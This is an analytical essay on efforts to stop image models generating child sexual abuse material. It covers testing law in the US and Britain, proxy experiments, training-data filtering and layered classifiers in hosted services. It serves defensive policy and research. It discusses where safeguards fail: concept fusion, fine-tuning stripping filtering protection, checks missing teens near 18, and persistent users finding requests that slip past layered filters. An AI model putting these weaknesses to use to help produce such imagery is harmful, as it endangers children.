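In the United States, whether eliciting an image is a crime depends partly on what the image shows, which a tester can't know in advance. Making a wholly synthetic image is lawful if it is not obscene, but the output may be obscene or resemble a real child. The *Anderegg* ruling protects only possession at home, so it doesn't help a company. Mithani (2025) says in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that federal law has no exemption for testers. Kale and colleagues treat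 all deliberate generation as illegal, which is the only safe assumption for a tester.

Releasing a model without testing it carries a different legal risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives may face criminal liability for CSAM that other people make with their models.

### Who may do what

Kale and colleagues summarise what each group may do, mainly from an American perspective.

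| Activity | General public | AI developers | Hotlines such as NCMEC | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold or view CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Use lists of hashes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train software on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

One exception lets some developers compute embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise what a picture contains) from CSAM they detect on their own platforms and use them to train detection software. For work that uses the images more directly, a developer needs to partner with a hotline or the police.

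Under these rules, NCMEC may store and study abuse images but may not generate one to test a model. Police are allowed to run this test but might lack the money or technical skill, and the companies that have both are not allowed to run it.

It is hard to find out what companies do instead. Kale and colleagues report that some test harmless substitutes and others avoid the subject altogether. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how. According to Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Stanford researchers interviewed NCMEC staff, government employees and victims, but could not get an interview with any company that sells red teaming. Thorn recommends red teaming as one of the most important precautions, but does less of it than it would like. One of its engineers told Mithani that the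 legal risks were too uncertain.

### Harmless substitutes

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used images of children wearing glasses as a harmless proxy for CSAM. They removed most pictures of children from the training data, trained image models on the rest, and measured how hard it was to get the models to produce images of children wearing glasses.

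They defined difficulty as the number of attempts a user needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

**1 − (1 − r)ⁿ**

The difficulty is the smallest number of attempts, *n*, that raises this chance to a chosen level. For a 95% chance, a user needs 14 attempts if *r* is 20% and 299 if it is 1%. A developer can convert attempts into time, add the time needed to alter the model, and check whether the total exceeds a limit. Creţu and colleagues suggest 20 years as an example.

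This is a direct measurement for children wearing glasses. Applying it to CSAM assumes that a model combines the illegal pair of concepts about as readily as the harmless pair. Nobody can check that assumption without making the illegal images, and the model might combine the illegal pair more readily or less readily.

The illegal combination might be harder for a model to produce than the blond hair and glasses in Kale and colleagues' experiment. Glasses are a small addition to a face and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, so a model may need fewer examples to learn to add them. But the illegal combination might also be easier, because real training data can contain abuse images that the filters missed, or medical pictures of children that already link the two concepts. The experiment had no such overlap. Offenders may also be more persistent than researchers.

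In the same experiment, models trained on 1,000 pictures of people in glasses and 4,000 of blond people without them drew blond people in glasses about 1.5% of the time when nobody specially steered them towards the combination. In a second test, the researchers steered a model towards black-haired people in glasses, and it drew them more than 25% of the time after training on only 250 pictures of people in glasses. The hair colours differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the size of the gap suggests that testers who record only what a model tends to draw may badly underestimate what a determined user can get from it. The models were also small, and the rates may differ for a large commercial one.

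A proxy test can't evaluate safeguards that work by recognising forbidden content. A hosted service should allow a picture of a child in glasses, so its producing one doesn't show whether its filters would stop CSAM. Proxy tests can disprove a general claim, such as that a model never combines concepts that appeared only separately in its training data, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular model is safe.

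Another approach is to test separately whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw nude adults. Under Thorn's rule, as Mithani describes it, a model that can do both can also produce sexual images of children. Both tests are generally legal, and the rule is a sensible warning sign. But it gives only a yes or no, so it can't measure how much harder one model is to misuse than another. A "no" isn't conclusive either. Elissa Redmiles, who worked on the glasses study, told Mithani that models still produced the combination after the team had filtered out about 94% of the pictures of children.

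### Tests that produce no pictures

In a text-only test, the tester sends written requests to a service's filter and records which ones it refuses, without letting the image model run. The refusal rate directly measures how the filter handles those requests, but it doesn't show what the model would have drawn for the ones that got through. Kale and colleagues also warn that testers' requests may not resemble what offenders type, in which case a high refusal rate would be misleading. The method is little use for an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can remove the filter.

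Hash lists let developers search training data for known abuse images without viewing the images on the list. If the matches are accurate, the number of matches is a direct count of the known images found, but most of Amazon's matches were inaccurate. The count also excludes abuse images that no hotline has seen, and it can't establish what a model will generate.

Embeddings and hotline partnerships help with testing detection software. A hotline can run a company's classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, on real CSAM and send back the scores. This is slow, and when a classifier performs worse than expected, Thorn's engineers have to wait for their partners' feedback. Outsiders also can't easily compare companies' scores, because there is no public benchmark.

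Researchers want to inspect a model's internal workings for signs that it can produce CSAM, without generating an image. Kale and colleagues list this as an open problem. Developing such a method would normally involve testing it on models known to have this ability, but looking for models trained on CSAM could expose researchers to legal risk.

### Britain's authorised testers

Britain plans to let selected organisations test safeguards directly by trying to elicit the illegal output. In November 2025 the government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities, such as the IWF, as authorised testers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, expects only a small number of organisations to qualify, according to its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

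Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a defence for people they authorise to test whether a technology can produce illegal images, or whether someone built or adapted it to do so. The defence can cover making and possessing realistic images, and possessing cartoon-like ones or an image generator. It can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) lists both among the purposes of the change.

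Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it doesn't authorise anyone by itself. Ministers must first write regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Testers have no new protection until that happens and a minister authorises their organisation. The regulations can set conditions and fees, create fines for breaking the conditions, and allow ministers to withdraw authorisation. AISI said it and the Home Office would consult experts on how to prevent leaks, limit what testers do and protect their wellbeing.

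Section 111 protects companies that want to test but doesn't require any company to do so. Campaigners have called for mandatory safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Ministers have a separate power to extend online safety duties to AI services, and must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already proposed regulations. That power covers internet services, so it wouldn't apply to a model running offline on someone's own computer.

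### A safe harbour in the United States

Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour law that would protect companies from prosecution for this kind of testing. In January 2026, after the Grok scandal, she wrote in the *New York Times* that current laws "don't adequately protect good-intentioned testers from prosecution", a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*. She urged Congress to hold hearings immediately, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

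Mithani describes three alternatives. The Justice Department could issue a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute. It set a precedent in 2022, when it adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could cancel either the order or the letter. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but these would be hard to extend to the whole industry.

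A promise from federal prosecutors also wouldn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' laws on AI-generated CSAM. Arkansas's possession law has an exception for testing, but a tester there could still face federal charges.

Pfefferkorn says some opponents in Congress see a safe harbour as a favour to large technology companies that deserve punishment. That is a weak reason to leave products untested. A better objection is that a safe harbour would remove one excuse for not testing but give careless companies no reason to start.

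### Consent, trauma and misuse

An authorised test could harm people even if nobody leaks the results. If a model was trained on photographs of real abuse, its output might resemble a survivor, who has not agreed to appear in a new image for any purpose. Testers can't ask permission from someone they haven't identified. Using survivors' photographs to train detection software raises a similar problem, although some survivors might welcome that use. Kale and colleagues recommend that companies consult survivors about data cleaning and the risk of victimising them again. Consultation would help set the rules, but it doesn't replace consent from the person shown.

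Testing may also harm the testers. Kale and colleagues cite research on psychological harm among police and content moderators, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Blurring images and automating part of the work can reduce exposure. But automation has limits because image models can respond unpredictably to unusual requests, which human testers are better at finding. Testers could also stop as soon as they have answered the question they set out to test, since a regulator rarely needs many illegal images to establish that a model can produce them.

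Some people fear that offenders would pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This would make the immunity harder to abuse, but it would exclude independent academics, who are probably more willing than a company to publish unflattering results. Britain's approach of authorising organisations in advance could include academics while still allowing checks on who they are and where they store the images.

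### Reading a published safety figure

Most developers publish no figures on this subject. Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators and found CSAM discussed only in the documentation for OpenAI's two Sora models. Five of the 14 had no model card, the standard document describing a model and its risks. The models whose documentation doesn't mention CSAM may still have safeguards against it, but outsiders have no published claims to check.

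When a developer does publish a number, it may be a direct measurement or an extrapolation, depending on what the testers observed. A classifier's detection rate on real CSAM directly measures its performance on that collection of images, and a refusal rate does the same for a model on that set of requests. The claim that a model "cannot" generate CSAM because it failed a proxy test, or because its training data contained no known abuse images, is an extrapolation, as is a CSAM detection rate calculated from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children.

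Direct testing can't prove that a model is safe either because, as Creţu and colleagues explain, nobody can try every request with every random starting point. If an authorised tester makes 1,000 independent attempts using one method and gets no illegal image, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone using the same method would have a 95% chance of success within about 1,000 attempts, which would take less than an hour and a half at five seconds per picture. A different method might also give a different result.

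Authorised testers could make the existing proxy research much more useful by running both a proxy test and the direct test on the same models. If models that easily combined harmless concepts also easily produced illegal images, researchers without authorisation could rely on proxies with more confidence. Section 111 doesn't require testers to publish such a comparison, but ministers could make publication a condition of authorisation while keeping the images secret.

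## Filtering the training data

Developers can try to prevent synthetic CSAM by controlling which images a model is trained on. If this works, the protection comes with every downloaded copy of the model and doesn't depend on monitoring what users type. A thorough developer would avoid suspect websites, use hash matching to remove known abuse images and run classifiers to find unknown ones. The developer would then remove either adult sexual content or images of children, so that the model cannot learn both. Each step misses some of the images it is meant to remove, and the last step is by far the hardest.

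### Suspect websites and known images

Leaving out whole websites is the easiest step. Developers can keep lists of sites to use or avoid, as Kale and colleagues describe, without anyone having to look at the pictures. But a list covers only sites that someone has already flagged, and abuse images also turn up on ordinary ones. The developer also has to know where each picture came from. Amazon said in January 2026 that it lacked this information for the suspected abuse images in its training data, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). By April, Amazon (2026) had traced web addresses for at least some of the images it had confirmed as abuse.

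Hash matching can use two kinds of fingerprint. A cryptographic hash changes completely after any change to the file, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little after resizing or recompression, so it also finds near-copies, but it sometimes matches innocent pictures by accident. Neither can find an image that no hotline or police force has listed.

### The LAION-5B case

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the public web. The non-profit LAION published it for researchers, and developers used parts of it to train popular open-weight image models. When the problem became public, LAION (2023) pointed out that it had run its own filters before publishing the list. It had also known the filters' limits, as an earlier message from its chat server showed. The message, quoted in a news story that the AI Incident Database reproduces, said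 there was "no guarantee" that the filters had removed everything illegal.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, checked the list with both kinds of hash, with classifiers, and by searching for pictures that resembled known abuse images. He found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) reports that further checks confirmed about a third of them. The confirmed total was 1,008, or about one in every 5.8 million links. LAION withdrew the list immediately.

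Outsiders can't tell how many of these images the models learned from. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that Stability AI, which trained the best-known of those models, said it had filtered the LAION data before using it. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel's team thought the images had probably made the models better at producing harmful pictures, and noted that some victims appeared many times. That is plausible, but testing it directly would mean training one model with the abuse images and another without them, then comparing what they produce, which almost nobody could do legally.

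LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset in August 2024. Hotlines in Britain and Canada had supplied 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel supplied about 3,100 more. LAION (2024) removed 2,236 suspect links that matched at least one of these hashes. The hotlines' lists accounted for at most 1,147 of the links, so a developer who used only those lists would have left at least 1,089, nearly half, in place. The hotlines had provided cryptographic hashes, which miss altered copies, whereas Thiel had also used perceptual hashes and classifiers.

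LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound, and thinks the number of links that led to abuse images was probably much lower because many of the links were dead. But the figure covers only what these lists could match, which leaves out altered copies and any abuse image that nobody had reported. Some of the dead links may also have worked before Thiel's count of working links in late 2023, so developers who downloaded the pictures a year earlier may have received abuse images that had since disappeared.

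Cleaning the list does not change models already trained on it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that many older models trained without this kind of filtering are still easy to get. Retraining a model from scratch on clean data would remove the influence of the abuse images, but it can be prohibitively expensive. Developers can instead use cheaper methods to try to erase a concept from a finished model. Kale and colleagues say these methods offer only a probability that the knowledge is gone, and that some requests can still bring it back.

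### Rare images and false alarms

Of the 1.1 million matches in Amazon's training data, 99.6% were false alarms, even though the scanner rarely flagged innocent pictures. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged at most about one innocent picture in 1,800. False alarms still outnumbered confirmed abuse images by about 250 to one, because confirmed abuse images made up at most about two in every million pictures.

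A loose setting like Amazon's makes sense for cleaning training data, because deleting a million innocent pictures from a collection of billions makes almost no difference to the model, whereas missing an abuse image means training on it. It is a poor choice for reporting, because every false alarm takes up time at a hotline that is trying to find real children. Amazon could have deleted every match and reported only those its staff had confirmed. It says it has since added filters that substantially reduce false alarms.

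Rarity also affects classifiers that look for uncatalogued abuse images. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collection of two billion pictures contains 4,000 such images, and a classifier finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everything else. It would flag 3,600 abuse images and about two million innocent pictures, and miss 400 abuse images. A developer can delete everything flagged, but identifying the 3,600 so that police could look for the children would require people to review about two million pictures.

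### Why removing abuse images is not enough

Even if developers found and removed all CSAM, the training data would still contain innocent pictures of children and legal pornography, which a model may be able to combine through concept fusion. To find out how many examples fusion needs, Kale and colleagues varied the number of glasses pictures in their hair-and-glasses experiment from 64 to 4,000, alongside 4,000 pictures of the chosen hair colour.

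When the training data included 750 pictures of people in glasses, an unprompted model generated blond people in glasses about 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 pictures, it did so 1.5% of the time. For a 95% chance of getting at least one, a user would need about 3,000 attempts in the first case and 200 in the second. Partial cleaning may therefore help, because accidental combinations would be rare if a developer got below this sharp threshold.

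Filtering is less promising if the user is trying to get the combination. When Kale and colleagues steered a model towards black-haired people in glasses, it drew them 9% of the time after training on only 64 pictures with glasses. At that rate, a user needs about 32 attempts for a 95% chance of getting at least one such image. They conclude that partial cleaning may work but would have to meet a high standard.

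How high depends on whether a model needs a certain share of examples to learn a concept or only a certain number. The experiment can't show which, because the number of hair pictures was fixed, so the number of glasses pictures and their share of the training data rose together. Sixty-four glasses pictures were about 1.6% of the total. In a collection of two billion, 1.6% would be 32 million pictures. A good filter might remove enough of them if the share matters, but if the number matters, almost no filter could get a collection that large below the threshold.

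### Removing adult content or removing children

A developer who wants to prevent fusion has to remove at least one of the two concepts. Removing people from the training data would remove both, but few customers would want the resulting model. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers did this and then could not get it to draw a person.

A company that doesn't want its model to make pornography has good reason to remove adult content from the training data, but deciding what counts is difficult. People disagree about when nudity is sexual, and some pictures, such as medical images of children, are hard to classify. LAION's stricter release drops about 176 million entries, or 3% of the original list, to remove "the majority" of adult material. If those entries included nine-tenths of the adult pictures, up to about 20 million would remain. The developers of one well-known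 open-weight model left out pictures that scored highly for adult content, but researchers later found that the model could still produce sexually explicit images.

Creţu and colleagues studied the other option, removing images of children from the training data. Being under 18 is at least clearly defined, although a picture may not show whether someone is. Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, also recommend removing images of children from any training data that includes adult sexual content. Before Creţu and colleagues' study, nobody had tested whether this works.

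### How many children the detectors miss

Creţu and colleagues tried more than 20 ways to automatically detect pictures of children. Some estimated age from faces or bodies. Some searched captions for up to 556 terms, such as "toddler". Others used AI models that answer questions about a picture or its caption. The main test set held about 10,000 pictures of people, 1,675 of which showed a child, including drawings and pictures of only part of a body.

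| What the best detector of each kind examined | Pictures of children it found | Other pictures it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

Adding captions to pictures cut the share of children that the detector missed from 12.1% to 6.1%, but more than tripled the false alarms. The best detector already flagged over a third of the pictures that showed no child, and reducing misses further in the same way would flag even more of them.

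A miss rate of 6.1% sounds small until it is applied to a full-sized training set. In the web collection that supplied these test pictures, about 7% of all pictures show a child. At the same rate, a collection of two billion would contain 140 million, and the number left after filtering would be

**2,000,000,000 × 0.07 × 0.061 ≈ 8.5 million**

Those 8.5 million pictures would make up only about 0.4% of the original collection, which might be few enough to help if concept fusion depends on their share of the training data. If it depends on their number, 8.5 million is still thousands of times more than the 1,000 examples that were enough in Kale and colleagues' experiment.

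Better detection also takes time and money. Checking two billion pictures one after another would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. Running many processors at once shortens this but costs more. For the larger of Creţu and colleagues' two training sets, the most accurate detector would have needed about 12,000 days and $23,400, so they used the cheaper detector they had chosen for the smaller set. It found only 87.3% of the pictures of children in the larger set.

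### Models trained with and without children

They then trained image models from scratch on two sets of pictures, one of 2.3 million and one of 34.3 million, all with a detectable human face. They trained on each set unfiltered and then filtered, with all other settings the same. After filtering, at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller set and about 519,000 in the larger.

The target was a child wearing glasses, a legal stand-in for CSAM. Paid raters who did not know the study's purpose scored on a seven-point scale how confident they were that each resulting picture showed a child in glasses. Creţu and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

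Filtering clearly had an effect, since raters were on average more than two points less confident about pictures from the filtered models than about those from the unfiltered ones. But a user can keep trying, so Creţu and colleagues also used their formula for repeated attempts to calculate how many a user needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If 30% of attempts succeed, for example, the user needs nine, because the chance is 94% after eight attempts and 96% after nine.

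The model trained on the smaller filtered set needed 12 attempts and the one trained on the larger set needed nine, which implies success rates of about 23% and 30%. With better-chosen requests, they needed nine and seven. A model can make a picture in seconds, so a user would need a minute or two.

Creţu and colleagues take the lower number for the larger set as confirmation that more training data makes a filtered model easier to misuse. That may be true, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data. The same detector missed a greater share of the children in the larger set, so pictures of children made up about 2% of the images left after filtering, compared with 0.6% in the smaller set. A better filter might have closed part of the gap.

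The clearest benefit of filtering, which the number of attempts doesn't measure, is that the children in the pictures looked older. They looked about seven and a half years old on average in the unfiltered models' pictures and about 15 in the filtered models' pictures. Even with better-chosen requests, the increase was at least six years after allowing for differences in style and quality. A user who wanted a picture of a younger child would therefore need more attempts than the reported number. The legal benefit is smaller, because 15-year-olds are also children. Some of the attempts counted as successes may also be doubtful, since many people can't tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old and the raters did not always agree.

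Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the protection, and it could add a concept even to a model whose original training data contained no examples of it.

### What else the filter removed

Filtering out children also changes what a model learns about other things that appear alongside them. When trained on the larger set, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because a set of pictures with faces contains few playgrounds without children. Its images of women and mothers looked more like paintings than photographs, and the mothers looked older. On the smaller set, where most pictures contain no people, filtering did not affect how well the model drew playgrounds.

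False alarms account for only some of this. Creţu and colleagues trained more models using detectors that raised fewer false alarms. This fixed two of the problems on the larger set but created new ones on the smaller set, including fewer recognisable playgrounds. Standard measures of overall picture quality barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would probably miss the side effects.

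None of these side effects seems a serious objection to preventing child abuse imagery. A bigger obstacle for a company is that the filter is meant to stop the model from drawing children at all, and publishers, advertisers and parents have innocent reasons to want pictures of children. A company could offer two models, one trained on images of children but no adult content, and the other on adult content but no images of children. Both would still depend on filters that miss some of the images they are meant to remove.

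### How much protection partial filtering gives

The experiments used a model design from 2022 and training sets no larger than about 1% of the size of those used for commercial models. Creţu and colleagues expect larger and newer models to need fewer attempts, because they combine concepts better and because the same filter would leave more pictures of children in a larger training set. But the illegal combination may be harder to produce than the proxy, which would make the true number of attempts higher.

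It would have to be far higher to meet Creţu and colleagues' example standard of 20 years. At five seconds per picture, a user could make about 126 million attempts in that time. To keep the chance of at least one success below 95%, the success rate per attempt would have to be under about one in 42 million. The filtered models' rate was about one in four, so filtering alone would fall far short even if the proxy were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

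Filtering is more useful for a hosted service that has other safeguards. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a service's output filter misses one illegal picture in 100. If the model produces such a picture in 60% of attempts, a user needs 498 attempts for a 95% chance of getting one past the filter. If data filtering reduces the model's rate to 20%, the user needs 1,497. Every extra attempt gives the company another chance to notice and close the account. The calculation assumes that the output filter works equally well on both models' pictures. This may be wrong, because data filtering tends to make the people in the pictures look older, and a classifier may find older teenagers harder to recognise as children.

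The evidence from these image models is much less encouraging for open-weight models, although Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research in which careful filtering made models more resistant to tampering. Removing known abuse images is worth doing whether or not a model is open-weight, if only because some survivors object to their use.

### What companies promised in 2024

In April 2024, companies including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to principles from Thorn and All Tech Is Human for developing, releasing and maintaining AI models. The principles include removing CSAM from training data and keeping depictions of children separate from adult sexual content.

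Reasonable evidence indicates that large companies now do the first of these. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan their training data and have reported suspected CSAM from it. Meta said it scans too, but did not say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it scans and has had nothing to report. A data scientist at Thorn described "a big shift" during 2025 in the number of developers asking for help cleaning their data. That year, companies other than Amazon sent NCMEC more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data.

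These are mostly the companies' own accounts, and the number of reports is a poor measure of effort. A company that finds nothing may have cleaner sources or a weaker search. Thorn's data scientist said that anyone who gathers "a ton of the Internet" will collect some CSAM, so a total of zero is harder to interpret than a small number.

There is almost no evidence on the second promise, although concept fusion makes it the more important one for what a model can produce. Amazon's account of how it follows the principles describes scanning for known CSAM, testing its models and blocking harmful requests, but does not mention separating children from adult content. Ó Ciardha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the industry did not curate data this way comprehensively.

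Courts may force some companies to disclose more about their training data. *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a class action filed on behalf of thousands of abuse survivors accuses xAI of training Grok on images and videos of their abuse. Outsiders cannot check this allegation without knowing what was in the training data.

Kale and colleagues want governments to make developers disclose whether they filtered their training data for CSAM. A yes-or-no answer would reveal little, since a company could truthfully say yes after checking only for exact copies of known images. It would be more useful to require companies to publish which concepts they tried to remove, what share of test examples their detectors found, and roughly how many images of children and how many sexual images of adults remained.

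## Classifiers on prompts and outputs in hosted services

Because data filtering leaves gaps, a company that hosts a model also needs to check each request, each uploaded photograph and each generated image. In companies' own tests, these checks block most adult sexual content. Companies publish almost no results on synthetic CSAM, so it is much less clear how well the checks stop it. xAI's safeguards plainly failed around New Year 2026.

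### From sign-in to report

When a user uploads a photograph to an image service and asks for it to be changed, a well-defended service has several chances to detect a problem.

| Layer | What it sees | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Stated age, payment details, earlier violations | New users and people who give false details |
| Prompt classifier | The written request | Harmful requests in harmless wording |
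| Model refusal | The conversation so far | Requests whose purpose the model misjudges |
| Upload checks | The user's photograph | Children who look like adults |
| Output classifier | The finished picture | People who look about 18 |
| Hash matching | The fingerprint of a file | Anything no hotline has listed |
| Human review | Flagged items and their context | Whatever nobody flagged |
| Account action and report | Violations the company has found | Users who return under another name |

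A prompt classifier takes little compute and runs before the model generates an image, but it checks only the text the user typed. An output classifier checks the generated image, so it can catch an illegal image that came from an innocent-sounding request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a service that uses both, plus a check that considers the uploaded image and the written request together.

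The combined check matters most for manipulated images of real children. The source is usually an ordinary photograph that isn't on any list of abuse images, and the service might allow the same request for an adult. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it avoided much of this difficulty by refusing to edit any realistic photograph of a child, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). The rule also blocked harmless requests from parents, but it removed the need to judge users' intentions.

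Hash matching can't recognise a newly generated picture, but it can detect known abuse files when users upload them. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* reports that some users upload CSAM and ask the chatbot to describe it. When GPT-4o's image service confirms a match with a known file, OpenAI rejects the file, bans the account and reports the case to NCMEC. Most of NCMEC's "actionable" AI-linked reports for 2025 concerned people altering existing abuse files, so hash matching probably still detects much of this misuse.

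Human reviewers can weigh context that software misses, though each review may expose them to abuse imagery. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists human review alongside automatic classifiers and blocklists from the IWF. A ban or report usually comes too late to stop the request that led to it, but a report may lead police to a child the user is abusing in person.

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers its first public video generator, says the company scans for CSAM even when other businesses build on its models, unless those businesses meet "rigorous criteria" for having it removed. Outsiders can't tell how much traffic this exemption leaves unscanned.

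### Why most flags are wrong

A classifier gives each prompt or output a score, and the company flags those that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent requests. As in Amazon's scans, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags when abuse is rare, even if the classifier is excellent.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives 10 million requests and 1 in 10,000 is abusive, which makes 1,000 abusive requests. The classifier detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 990 abusive requests and raises 99,990 false alarms, so the share of flags that are right is

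**990 ÷ (990 + 99,990) ≈ 1%**

A company can reduce false alarms by running another check on whatever the previous one flagged. In the table below, all the checks are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

| Checks that must all flag a request | Abusive requests caught | Innocent requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Two | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |
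| Three | 970 | 10 | 99% |

The company could instead block any request that either of two checks flags. Hardly any abusive requests would then get through, but the company would also block about 199,000 innocent ones.

The better arrangement depends on what happens after a flag. Blocking an innocent user's picture does little harm, so a service can reasonably block on a single flag. A police inquiry or a permanent ban can seriously harm an innocent person, so a company should have stronger evidence before it reports or bans anyone.

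Real checks also tend to make some of the same mistakes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that in standard mode, the model produced 685 pictures that broke various OpenAI rules. The image check caught 87.3% of them, the prompt check 77.2%, and the two together 96.1%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, about 20 pictures would have got past both, but 27 did. In a slower "thinking" mode, 58 got past both, compared with an expected 56.

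That gives some support for layering checks, at least on a fixed set of test requests. An offender who keeps adjusting his requests may find some that both checks miss.

Extra layers can also block more acceptable requests. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator with requests from outside red teamers, adding the chat model's own refusals to the other checks cut the share of outputs that broke the rules from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the share of acceptable requests wrongly refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. A company with impatient customers has a commercial reason to stop adding layers, although few people would object to the wrongful refusals if they affected only requests involving children.

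### Apparent age near 18

Small children are fairly easy to recognise. People in their late teens and early twenties are harder to classify because their appearance doesn't show whether they are under 18. A generated person has no actual age, so a classifier can only judge how old the person looks.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a classifier's age estimates follow a bell curve around a person's true age, with a standard deviation of three years. If the service treats anyone with an estimated age below 18 as a child, it misses 37% of 17-year-olds. To identify 99% of them, it must raise the cut-off to 24, which would also classify 84% of 21-year-olds as children.

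For GPT-4o, OpenAI tuned the classifier for uploaded photographs to label borderline cases as children. In OpenAI's test, it identified 97% of realistic children as children but only 78% of realistic adults as adults. The Sora card also acknowledges research suggesting that such software may underestimate the ages of people from certain racial groups, which would lead to more wrongful refusals for adults in those groups.

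A service that blocks all sexual imagery can largely avoid the problem, because it doesn't need to decide whether a nude figure is 17 or 19. One that allows adult nudity must judge age correctly every time. xAI took on this harder task in August 2025, when it gave Grok a mode designed for adult content, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*.

### What the system cards measure

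OpenAI has published more numbers in the system cards for its recent models than Google or xAI have in theirs, but none of its numbers measures the share of attempts to make synthetic CSAM that its services stop. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers OpenAI's second video generator, reports on sexual content involving adults.

| Model and source | What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
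| Sora (OpenAI) | Recognising realistic children in pictures | 1,555 of 1,589 found |
| GPT-4o image generation (OpenAI) | Recognising realistic children in pictures | 97% of 1,113 found |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | Blocking sexual videos of adults | 96.0% blocked, or 98.4% where a real person's likeness was used |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI) | Blocking rule-breaking pictures of every kind | 96.1% caught, or 87.5% in thinking mode |
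| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (OpenAI) | Requests designed to produce forbidden sexual pictures | Forbidden picture shown for 0.52% of requests |

The top two rows measure whether software detects a child, which is only part of recognising abuse. Sora's classifier also wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic adults. (These figures come from the card's counts, because its percentages for two groups of adults appear to be swapped.) It flagged 323 of 1,050 fictitious children too, such as cartoons, which OpenAI meant to allow if they were not sexual. About 81% of its flags were correct, but nearly a third of the test pictures showed realistic children. The share of correct flags would be lower on a service where few pictures do.

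The Sora 2 evaluation comes closest to an ideal test. OpenAI ran adversarial requests through a version of the model without its usual refusals, then checked whether the safeguards blocked the results. It could do this for sexual imagery of adults, because that imagery is legal, but not for sexual imagery of children.

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, the percentages match one forbidden sexual picture shown in 193 requests. Its sister model, Flare, would have shown two and the older Images 2.0 four. OpenAI says none of the differences in pictures shown is statistically significant. With a single failure in 193, the true rate could be nearly 3%. The sexual category isn't divided by age, so we can't tell from this result whether pictures of minors are more or less likely to get through. OpenAI says it runs several sets of tests for higher-risk categories around minors, but it doesn't report their results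 in the card.

The headline safety rate also depends on the denominator. OpenAI reports that 99.1% of adversarial requests to Images 2.0 ended safely, but most of those requests never led the model to make a forbidden picture. Of the forbidden pictures it made, the checks missed 3.9%. In thinking mode, the checks missed 12.5%, but the headline rate was slightly higher, at 99.2%, because the model made far fewer forbidden pictures.

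Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) all list CSAM first among the content Google's policies aim to prevent. They also describe automated tests, human red teaming and evaluations by staff outside the development team. They report many scores for picture quality but none for child safety. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, however, states that specialist teams evaluated child safety separately from the developers. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* describes checks from the user's first request to the final output, including some for known CSAM.

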